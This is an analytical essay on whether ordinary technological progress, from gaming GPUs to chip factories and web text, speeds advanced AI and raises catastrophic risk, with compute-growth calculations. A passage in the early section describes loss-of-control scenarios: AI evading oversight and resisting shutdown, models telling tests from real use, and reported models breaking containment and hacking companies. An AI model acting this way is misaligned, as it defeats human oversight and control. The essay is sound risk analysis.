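# Does Ordinary Technological Progress Add to the Risk from Advanced AI, and Is That a Reason to Oppose Technology?

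## The argument and what it assumes

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on many technologies that people developed for other reasons. Electronics firms built graphics processing units for video games, and AI researchers later found that these chips, which do many simple calculations at once, were suited to training AI models. Companies now use such chips to train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT on enormous collections of text, much of which people put on the web to inform, amuse or sell things to one another. Advanced AI also depends on a rich economy, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

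Some people conclude from chains like this that nearly every technological advance brings dangerous AI closer, and a few conclude that the world should slow technological progress in general. Others think any argument that reaches that conclusion must contain a mistake, or reply that societies can restrain AI without restraining other technology.

In this argument, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including AI research itself. "Ordinary technological progress" means advances that people make for purposes other than building advanced AI, such as better gaming hardware, power plants and medicines. A "catastrophe" is human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss.

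1. Ordinary technological progress contributes to advanced AI.
2. Bringing advanced AI forward raises the chance of catastrophe.
3. So ordinary technological progress raises the chance of catastrophe.
4. People should oppose whatever raises that chance, unless its benefits outweigh the added danger.
5. So people should oppose technological progress broadly.

The argument has gaps. Step 3 omits other dangers that progress might remove while adding to the danger from AI. The last step also needs an unstated premise that the added danger outweighs the benefits of progress. Even then, opposing all technological progress would have to be a sensible way to address the part that does the damage.

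People do make the first half of the argument about particular technologies. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) argues that quantum computers could simulate molecules and materials, which would speed up research in many fields. It argues that this would add to man-made risk, which is already higher than humanity can sustain. Its concern is dangerous technology in general, of which AI is only one example. The paper also offers a counter-argument, that the simulations might help to reduce existential risk.

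### Why advanced AI worries some researchers and not others

Researchers disagree about how near advanced AI is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the survey, 22.3 percent thought that AI already matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and another 24.3 percent expected it to within two years. Yet 52.4 percent thought that reaching this level would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the split fairly represents the field. Company leaders tend to sound surer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He meant AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field.

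The case for worry starts from the fact that developers train these systems on examples rather than writing out instructions for them to follow. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of the resulting models remain poorly understood. If such a system became able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist being shut down, people might lose control of it with no clear way to regain it. Aaron Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies this danger, argues in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that developers are trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. Tests may give little warning, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this kind of loss of control, but their evidence stops before December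 2025. TVW mentions later reports of models that broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. Those episodes were nothing like a permanent loss of control, but they make the early steps of the scenario less hypothetical than they were a year ago.

The worry also doesn't depend on AI turning against its makers. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the main question is how much power an AI system gives anyone (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). Even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if a doomsday cult used it.

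Sceptics object on several grounds. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and is much more afraid of a few owners controlling everyone's information. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains, in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers such as AI in nuclear operations need rigorous assessment. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Franzen's view is sometimes close to Nielsen's, but they disagree about whether the damage could be total.

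Expert estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle the question. Scher puts the median answer in a survey of AI researchers at about 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what its developers intend, puts it above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence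 very weak, and a further group thought too little is known to give any figure.

These estimates do not all measure the same thing, and none can be based on counts of past cases. Definitions of catastrophe also vary. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, but the paper counts a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. The estimates do support a weaker point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that none of its scenarios is inevitable, but argues that a warning of extinction deserves consideration when it comes from many leading experts, a good number of them outside the industry. That is enough reason to examine the rest of the argument, but the estimates do not help determine how much an ordinary technological advance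 adds to the risk.

### Three claims that people run together

The argument makes three claims, and someone who objects to it may be objecting to any of them. The causal claim is that ordinary progress contributes to advanced AI. The net claim is that progress raises the total risk of catastrophe, even after counting its protective effects. The practical claim is that people should therefore oppose progress. People can easily move from one claim to the next without noticing, but evidence for one may not support the next.

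*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats an estimate that engineered pandemics carry about a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe this century. The remaining figures here are invented. Suppose cheaper DNA sequencing helps health services catch new pathogens early and cuts that chance by a tenth, or about 0.33 percentage points. Suppose it also gives AI developers biological data and eager investors, adding 0.1 points to the chance of a catastrophe from AI. The causal claim would then be true of sequencing, but the net claim would be false, because total risk would fall by about 0.23 points.

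Real cases are harder because the protective effects are difficult to foresee. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that better computer hardware is probably bad on balance. He grants that hardware made possible the internet and, through it, a community of people who study AI risk, but he suspects that existing hardware is already good enough for most such purposes. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Kenzi Amodei replies that people could have wrongly made the same judgement at almost any point in history. In the 1800s, for example, people probably thought there were already enough machines. Her reply gives a reason to distrust anyone's sense that the useful part of a trend is over, though it doesn't show that Bostrom is wrong about hardware.

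The practical claim can also be false even if the net claim is true. A new power station that supplies a town, its hospital and a large data centre might add slightly to the total risk on balance, but the town might gain enough to justify building it anyway. Alternatively, the government could restrict what goes on in the data centre and leave the power station alone. Such selective restraint is possible only where people can separate the dangerous use from the rest, and the mathematician John von Neumann doubted as early as 1955 that they generally can.

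The economist Matt Clancy reaches a similar separation by another route in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He argues that whether faster science is desirable depends mainly on the risk of extinction or a comparable collapse. But he finds only weak evidence that faster science meaningfully raises that risk, and gives about even odds that it could lower it. He therefore recommends that policymakers pursue faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. Weak evidence is compatible with a real effect, though, so a reader who puts enormous weight on extinction may be less willing to separate the two.

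*We can prevent progress*, a forum post, objects that people who call every gain in tools and knowledge "progress" have assumed that things are getting better, which is the point in dispute. In Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, Matthew Yglesias expects that even technology's keenest defenders would admit that a decade of improvement in making and distributing fentanyl has been bad. One bad technology is a reason to judge technologies case by case, but not a reason to oppose them all.

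### What counts as a contribution

Measuring an advance's contribution to the risk requires comparing actual history with a history in which the advance did not happen. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes this kind of comparison for the whole future. He draws humanity's value over time as a curve and measures an action's worth by the area between the curves with and without the action. This report compares when and how advanced AI arrives in the two histories.

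Suppose a laboratory finds a cheaper way to make memory chips eight months before a rival would have. Its contribution is at most eight months of cheaper memory. Advanced AI comes eight months sooner only if memory was the only bottleneck. If developers were short of electricity instead, the date may hardly change. Bengio and colleagues list data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI before 2030, so a power plant's contribution depends on which shortage is limiting developers, and it can change from one year to the next.

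This is why AI's dependence on some earlier technology proves little. AI also depends on agriculture, but another good harvest does not bring it detectably closer.

An advance in hardware could make the arrival of machine intelligence more dangerous even if it didn't change the date. According to Bostrom, abundant hardware lets developers build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. It also allows small projects to compete, and these may care less about safety. And if a great deal of computing power is already available when the breakthrough comes, AI may then improve so fast that nobody has time to react.

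### Speed and order

Moving everything forward differs from moving some things forward relative to others. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts all of civilisation, including its science, economy and morals, exactly one year ahead of where it would have been. If q(t) is the quality of life t years from now and T is the time at which humanity ends, the burst replaces q(t) with q(t+1). The result depends on what happens to T.

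If the end date is fixed, as it would be with an asteroid already on its way, the total changes from the area under q between 0 and T to the area between 1 and T+1. Humanity skips a year at today's standard and gets an extra year at the final standard, which may be far higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, as it would if some invention killed everyone soon after its discovery, the area runs only from 1 to T. Humanity then loses the first year without getting an extra one at the end. Ord does not try to say which kind of ending is more likely. He objects that people who argue for progress usually skip the question, and that a historical record of rising living standards, however solid, cannot answer it.

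The second case is a problem for advocates of progress, but it does not quite support the numbered argument. In that case, a catastrophe that was coming anyway comes a year early, and its probability stays the same. Step 2 holds that bringing AI forward makes catastrophe more *likely*, which requires AI to be sped up more than the work of making it safe. If AI arrives a year sooner and safety work is also a year further along, humanity is exactly as well prepared as before. Across-the-board acceleration speeds up all technologies by the same proportion, so it leaves their order unchanged. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to think that ordinary progress helps AI more than it helps safety.

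The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. In Nielsen's example, the world would look very different if someone had built an effective missile shield before many countries deployed intercontinental missiles rather than after. Such cases are the rationale for Bostrom's policy of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

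But the order in which technologies arrive does not always favour later AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes how earlier AI could be safer. If AI comes late, humanity may first have to get through synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons without its help, and then still face the risk from AI. If AI comes early and does what its makers want, it could help with the other dangers. That condition is important, because if early AI went catastrophically wrong, humanity would not survive to face them.

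### Who accepts which part

Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, accepted the broad conclusion, though mainly for reasons of human freedom. Ord comes close to a milder version but doesn't endorse it. He reasons that if advancing all progress turned out to be bad but advancing some parts of it good, then advancing the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything. He adds that this might even be a case for delaying technological, economic and scientific progress while moral and institutional progress caught up.

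Far more people accept that ordinary progress contributes to AI but take the argument little or no further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Scher's institute, suspected in 2013 that slower economic growth would be good news, but he did not propose trying to slow it. Nielsen writes that "anything contributing to science and technology has come to seem more questionable" to him, but he wants faster work on safety alongside faster work on everything else. The politicians and scientists now calling for restraint mostly want it for AI alone. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, wants to slow the most advanced systems, and the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

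LeCun rejects the premise that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. So do the people whom Nielsen labels "accels", who want to speed up work on superintelligence and deny or play down the danger. If the premise is false, it does not matter how much the games industry contributed to AI's development.

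## How ordinary technologies became inputs to AI

Whether ordinary progress contributes to advanced AI doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about the danger can still test the claim against history. They can test it on three of AI's inputs, which are chips, the factories that make them, and data. Showing that AI developers came to rely on these inputs is fairly easy, but estimating how much later AI would have come without them is much harder.

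### From video games to AlexNet

Graphics hardware began as an expensive product for a few professional users. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, by Dally, Keckler and Kirk, describes a company that opened in 1968 and built machines filling several equipment racks, for uses such as flight simulators. In the 1990s, games consoles created a mass market for 3-D graphics, and entrepreneurs founded over 60 companies to bring similar graphics to personal computers. One of them, NVIDIA, started in 1993 and released its first graphics processing unit, or GPU, in 1999.

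A game stores an object as a mesh of triangles and describes each corner by its coordinates x, y and z. To show the object from a new angle, the chip multiplies every corner by the same grid of numbers, or matrix. The corner's new horizontal position is a weighted sum of the old coordinates:

x′ = m₁x + m₂y + m₃z + m₄

Similar sums give the other coordinates. The calculation for each corner doesn't depend on the results for the others, so a chip with many small processors can work on many corners at once.

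A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, also runs on weighted sums. It consists of simple units in layers. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the outputs of one layer, a unit in the next layer computes:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b are numbers that training adjusts, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. Calculating these changes is also mostly matrix multiplication. If one layer of 4,096 units feeds another of the same size, a single picture requires about 16.8 million multiplications between those two layers alone.

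An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to this work because much of its area goes to handling complicated instructions that branch in different directions. A GPU uses more of its area for plain arithmetic. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPUs also have a memory connection at least ten times as wide as those of many CPUs.

For years, a GPU could do little except draw. Games developers wanted more elaborate effects, so from 2001 NVIDIA let them program parts of the chip. Dally and colleagues report that one GPU of the period could do 108 billion calculations per second, while a comparable CPU managed 8 billion, but scientists who wanted to use this speed had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing triangles. In 2006 NVIDIA launched CUDA, which let people program the chip directly in a language resembling C. The first graphics cards to support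 it cost $599 and $449, and Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) described their initial target market as "hardcore gamers". When NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version of the CUDA tools, it suggested using them for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling.

NVIDIA chose to put CUDA in every gaming chip because programmers write for machines that many people own. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, the company's chief executive says that CUDA raised the cost of the chips by 50 percent and that gamers would not pay extra for it. Huang links the decision to a fall in NVIDIA's market value from around $7 billion to about $1.5 billion. He may be overstating CUDA's effect, since NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2012) shows that the company was also dealing with defective chips and the resulting lawsuits in 2008, the year of the financial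 crisis. But his account explains how CUDA reached researchers, many of whom already had the hardware because they played games or built their own computers.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained neural networks on one of these gaming cards. The card was 12 to 72 times faster than a CPU, depending on the network. A network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The earlier networks they list for comparison had fewer than 4 million.

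The result that convinced the field came three years later. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network now called AlexNet, which they trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. They entered it in a 2012 contest to identify the objects in photographs, where each program could make five guesses per picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

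Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that the cards' memory and their own patience for long training runs limited the size of the network, and that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This is some of the best evidence for the causal claim, because the researchers were predicting that progress in another industry would advance AI before anyone knew how far it would go.

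### Photographs, piecework and web text

AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs. Most earlier labelled collections had only tens of thousands. Researchers gathered ImageNet's pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where workers do short tasks for small payments.

The collection had to be large. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, so with too few pictures it could have memorised them without learning anything that applied to new ones. Even the contest's 1.2 million training pictures were too few on their own, so the team had to add shifted and mirrored copies and switch off half the units in some layers at random during training. With a collection fifty times smaller, memorisation would have been a much worse problem.

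The people who took and posted the photographs in ImageNet did so for their own reasons, using cheap digital cameras and the web, and not to help AI. Researchers then built ImageNet to teach computers to recognise objects. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the work strained its leader's research budget, and few people paid attention to the collection for a couple of years after its release in 2009. Ordinary technology made the photographs abundant, but somebody still had to see a use for them and do a great deal of tedious work.

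Language models need less of that work. A developer can train one to predict the next word in a passage, which the passage already contains, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, mostly on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. People contributed to AI simply by writing those pages.

Web pages written today may contribute less to AI than older ones did. Huang expects AI systems to generate most training data in future. He sells the chips they would run on, so he has an interest in that forecast. If he is right, the web has already made its main contribution to AI, and stopping people from writing online would do little to delay its further development.

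### Chip factories

NVIDIA designs chips but pays other companies to make them. Tech ARP's *The World's First DX10 GPUs* reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made the first CUDA-capable chip, which had 681 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. By 2020 NVIDIA was selling the A100, a data-centre chip with 54 billion transistors, about 79 times as many.

Manufacturers achieved this mainly by improving lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Each generation of finer patterns needs new machines and often a new factory, at a cost of billions of dollars. A manufacturer can recover that money only by selling enormous numbers of chips, and for most of this period the buyers who wanted that many were makers of personal computers and phones. Apple was selling iPhones with chips from TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2018, two years before the release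 of the A100, which used the same generation of technology.

NVIDIA's sales followed a similar pattern. Its *2011 Annual Review* (2011) reports that the company sold more than a billion gaming GPUs in 12 years. In the shareholder letter in the *2012 Annual Review* (2012), Huang credited GPUs for gamers, designers and scientists with most of the growth in the company's $4.0 billion revenue.

The evidence for this chain is weaker than for the other two. The dates show that AI chips used manufacturing methods already used for phones, but not how much of the cost phone buyers covered or whether other customers would have paid for the same factories a few years later. The relationship has also changed. In 2017 NVIDIA began adding circuits specifically for neural networks to its chips, and AI companies now buy enough chips to pay for much of the next advance themselves.

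### Ordinary progress that may have delayed AI

Advances in computing did not necessarily bring AI closer. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are the best ideas. Hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the CPUs of the day were too poorly suited to matrix multiplication to train large networks.

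Rapid progress in CPUs was part of the trouble. Hooker explains that the next generation of ordinary processors might overtake a specialised chip. Some people tried anyway. The maker of the Connection Machine, a 1985 computer with a highly unusual design, went bankrupt after military research funding dried up. In the 1990s, engineers built promising chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Popular programming languages also favoured a rival approach to AI, in which people wrote out rules of logic by hand.

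So faster CPUs probably held neural networks back for a time, even though the same improvements in manufacturing later made powerful GPUs possible. Hooker doesn't estimate which effect was larger. GPUs may be influencing research in the same way now. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) observes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, fits GPUs unusually well, which attracts further investment and can make the design look inevitable. If a better design exists that runs badly on GPUs, the games industry may have sped up progress with transformers while making the better design harder to find. That is speculation, but it means the claim that computing contributes to AI has to be about computing as a whole, because it may not be true of every advance.

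### Vaccines, sewers and wheat

Sanitation, vaccines and crop breeding have a much more remote connection to neural networks than gaming cards do. Vaccines keep children alive and adults at work, which makes a country richer, and a richer country trains more engineers and buys more computers. Better wheat lets fewer farmers feed everyone, so more people can do other jobs.

Excluding this contribution because the path is long would be arbitrary, since the path from flight simulators to ChatGPT is also long. But the effect of any single advance is likely to be tiny. Suppose a new vaccine raises the world's output by 0.1 percent, a huge success, and that advanced AI is 20 years of work away. If all the effort going into AI also rose by 0.1 percent, and AI arrived proportionally sooner, it would come about a week earlier. These figures are invented, and the assumptions favor a larger effect.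 Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer, so a vaccine may not increase the population in the long run.

Technologies that contribute to AI indirectly, by making people healthier or richer, also help with everything else people do, including work on making AI safe. A faster GPU is much more useful for training AI than for negotiating a treaty about it, whereas a healthier population helps with both.

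Without sewers, cities might have stayed too small and poor to support a computer industry. But one more sewage treatment plant, like one more harvest, hardly changes when advanced AI arrives.

### What would have happened without games hardware

Researchers who discuss this mostly agree that GPUs were very important, but they don't say how many years of progress GPUs were worth. Dally and colleagues call fast, programmable hardware the missing ingredient, since the methods and large datasets already existed. Two of the three work for NVIDIA. Hooker has no such connection but reaches a similar view, calling the arrival of suitable hardware a "fluke". She adds that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

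Understanding AI goes further and says that AlexNet would have been impossible without CUDA. That is fair for AlexNet, whose code relied on CUDA, but it would be too strong a claim about neural networks in general. Hooker cites researchers who were using GPUs for them in 2004 and 2006, before NVIDIA released CUDA to the public. NVIDIA's rival ATI was also adapting graphics chips for general computing around the same time. If NVIDIA had failed in 1995, one of the other 60 companies might well have taken its place, so the games market as a whole probably mattered much more than any one firm in it.

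Raina and colleagues found that GPUs gave speed-ups of 12 to 72 times over CPUs. As a rough estimate, if GPUs had never existed, research budgets had stayed fixed, and CPU computing power at a given price had doubled every two years, researchers would have waited about 7 to 12 years for CPUs to match those speeds. The delay could have been longer, because power limits were already constraining CPU speeds. I think it would more likely have been shorter, because researchers could have tried other approaches instead of waiting.

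In 2012, Google researchers trained a large network on still frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 CPU cores, and it learned to detect cats. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post by one of the company's employees, credited the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem". Other researchers soon repeated the task with far less equipment. Hooker reports four GPUs and two CPU cores, while Dally and colleagues report 48 GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes large clusters of machines and GPUs as alternative ways to reach the same goal, each with its own engineering problems.

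Without gaming cards, a rich company could still have pursued neural networks in 2012, but three people at the University of Toronto could hardly have done so with parts from a computer shop. Gaming hardware affected who could do AI research as well as how soon it advanced. Without it, AI research might have been slower and done by fewer groups, and it is not obvious whether that would have been safer.

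Specialised chips are the other possible substitute. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites seven efforts to build fast hardware for neural networks in the 1990s alone. Plenty of people wanted such hardware, but they lacked a product cheap enough for wide use. The paper credits the huge and competitive games market with driving GPU prices down. Another mass market might eventually have done the same, but it is difficult to name one that needed so much of the same arithmetic so early.

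### What tracing causes backwards leaves out

Working backwards from AlexNet finds only the technologies that led to it and misses the much larger number that didn't. Peddie (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, remarks that the path from computer graphics to AI looks logical in retrospect, although the people who took each step often had no idea where it was going. We can't estimate how often ordinary advances help AI from three famous successes. A historian would have to pick advances without knowing the outcome, perhaps by drawing patents from 1985 at random, and then follow them forward.

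We can't tell from cases like AlexNet how much each cause contributed. AlexNet needed training methods from the 1980s, a million labelled pictures and fast chips. It would have failed in 2012 if any one of them had been missing, so giving each full credit would count the same success three times.

Hindsight also makes the connections look easier to predict than they were. NVIDIA made graphics processors, but its letter to shareholders in April 2012, the year of AlexNet's victory, discusses phones, cars, supercomputers and oil exploration, and never mentions neural networks. Specialists could already see the link. Raina and colleagues wrote in 2009 that graphics processors might transform the field, although they had in mind a different kind of network from AlexNet.

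Someone in 1990 who wanted to delay advanced AI would probably have opposed the Connection Machine, or Japan's government-backed "fifth generation" computer project, which suited the rule-based approach to AI. Neither led to today's systems, and hardly anyone at the time would have thought to worry about games consoles.

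## How much of AI's advance general progress accounts for

Researchers estimate how much ordinary technology speeds up AI by measuring how fast AI's inputs grow and dividing that growth among its causes. The input they measure best is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

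A developer can get more training compute by spending more money or by buying chips that do more calculations per dollar. It can also improve its methods and data, so that a model reaches the same performance with fewer calculations. Researchers call this last kind of gain algorithmic efficiency, and they multiply the three factors together to get "effective compute":

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

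Suppose a developer doubles its spending, uses chips that do 1.5 times as many calculations per dollar, and adopts a method that needs a third as many calculations for the same performance. Its effective compute rises 9-fold (2 × 1.5 × 3). The new model should perform about as well as one trained the old way with nine times the original number of calculations.

### If chips improved half as fast

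Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The product of these, 5.2, is close to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute, though the figures cover different periods. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year. On these figures, effective compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 × 3, or about 15.6-fold a year.

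Because the factors multiply, adding up their percentage increases does not give each one's share. Their logarithms do add up:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 + ln 3 = 1.25 + 0.40 + 1.10 = 2.75 = ln 15.6

On this measure, spending accounts for 45.6 percent of the growth, chips for 14.5 percent and algorithmic efficiency for 39.9 percent.

Suppose that advanced AI is ten years away at these rates, and that chip progress slows to half its logarithmic rate. Performance per dollar would rise by 22 percent a year instead of 49 percent, and the yearly total would fall from 2.75 to 2.55. Advanced AI would then take 10 × 2.75 / 2.55 years, or about 10.8, so a drastic slowdown across the whole industry would delay it by about nine months. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would take 11.7 years. One better way of printing circuits would change the arrival date by far less than either.

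The ten years are invented, and the calculation works only if advanced AI requires some fixed amount of effective compute. Nobody knows whether it does. The rates are also less precise than their decimal places make them look.

### How firm the rates are

Epoch AI got the 49 percent figure by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The estimate's range is 36 to 66 percent, which would put chips' share of the growth between about 12 and 18 percent. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

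Earlier estimates of the yearly improvement in performance per dollar were lower. Rahman (2024) estimated around 30 percent, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives about 40 percent, a doubling every 2.07 years, for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used. The methods differ, so chips may not be improving any faster now.

Performance per dollar also depends on what sellers charge. Google's TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own use, offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar of late 2025. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. If NVIDIA cut its prices, measured chip progress would speed up without any technical improvement.

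Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary much more. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he said his answer might change from day to day.

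The usual method is to compare models that reached the same performance at different dates and measure how far the training compute fell. There are few such models, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made more careful comparisons, but its estimates still ranged from 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method quite unreliable.

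The highest estimates also measure something slightly different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a level another model has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But somebody had to train the original first, so gains of this kind do little to bring forward the first advanced AI.

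Prices provide another kind of evidence. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of getting a given level of performance from a model falls 5- to 10-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the fall was about 3-fold a year when they looked only at openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That matches the common estimate for training, but it concerns the cost of running models, and the match may be partly luck.

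### What "algorithmic" progress consists of

Very little of this factor looks like ordinary progress, because AI researchers develop most of the methods for AI. The same may be true of the data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer methods. He points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which each earn around $1 billion a year, and he thinks most of that comes from labelling data for AI developers. AI companies order this data specially, unlike the photographs in ImageNet.

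Some of the gain credited to algorithms may come from compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without certain innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. An earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach's team could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after including innovations they had not tested themselves.

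The transformer seems to explain much of the difference. In the team's experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gain (measured in logarithms) at the scale of 2023's leading models to this one change. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations and the team extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

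If the team is right, part of the progress credited to algorithms should be credited to spending and chips. In the extreme case, where every gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on growing compute, chips would account for 24 percent of progress. The table compares that case with others, all assuming 3.5-fold spending growth and 1.49-fold chip progress.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Chips' share of growth | Ten-year path if chip progress halves |
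|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17% | 10.9 years |
| 3-fold | 14.5% | 10.8 years |
| 10-fold | 10% | 10.5 years |
| 50-fold | 7% | 10.4 years |
| 3-fold, all dependent on compute | 24% | 11.4 years |

The delay ranges from less than five months to about sixteen. Even the longest delay is modest for a change that would hurt every industry that buys computers.

### Who pays for better chips

Even the part of AI's advance that comes from better chips is no longer mostly a by-product of other industries. In the year to January 2016, by contrast, NVIDIA had revenue of $5.0 billion, about three quarters of it from products for personal computers. About 85 percent of that portion came from graphics chips for games and professional design. Gamers and designers therefore provided roughly $3.2 billion, more than twice the $1.3 billion NVIDIA spent on research and development. Data-centre chips brought in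 $97 million in the last quarter of that year, or about 7 percent of revenue, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q4 FY 2016 Results*.

A year later, gaming was still Nvidia's main source of revenue. Nvidia's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) lists $4.1 billion from gaming and $830 million from data centres. The company was already crediting AI with the growth in data-centre revenue.

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, of which $193.7 billion came from data centres. Gaming revenue had nearly quadrupled to $16.0 billion, but it was only 7 percent of the total. It was also less than the $18.5 billion Nvidia spent on research and development, so gaming sales alone could no longer have paid for that research. By the quarter to October 2026, data centres provided 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

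A campaign against buying gaming hardware in 2012 might have slowed the development of AI chips considerably. The same campaign today would cost NVIDIA a small part of its revenue, and the company would still have its main reason to improve its chips. Gaming now also benefits from AI spending, since AI customers pay for most of the development of the Blackwell generation of chips, which gamers also buy.

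The factors in the calculation are not independent. AI spending pays for better chips, so if it fell, chip progress would probably slow too. Cheaper computing, in turn, makes AI products cheaper, which can attract more customers and therefore more spending. The shares describe how fast each factor grew, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if one were removed.

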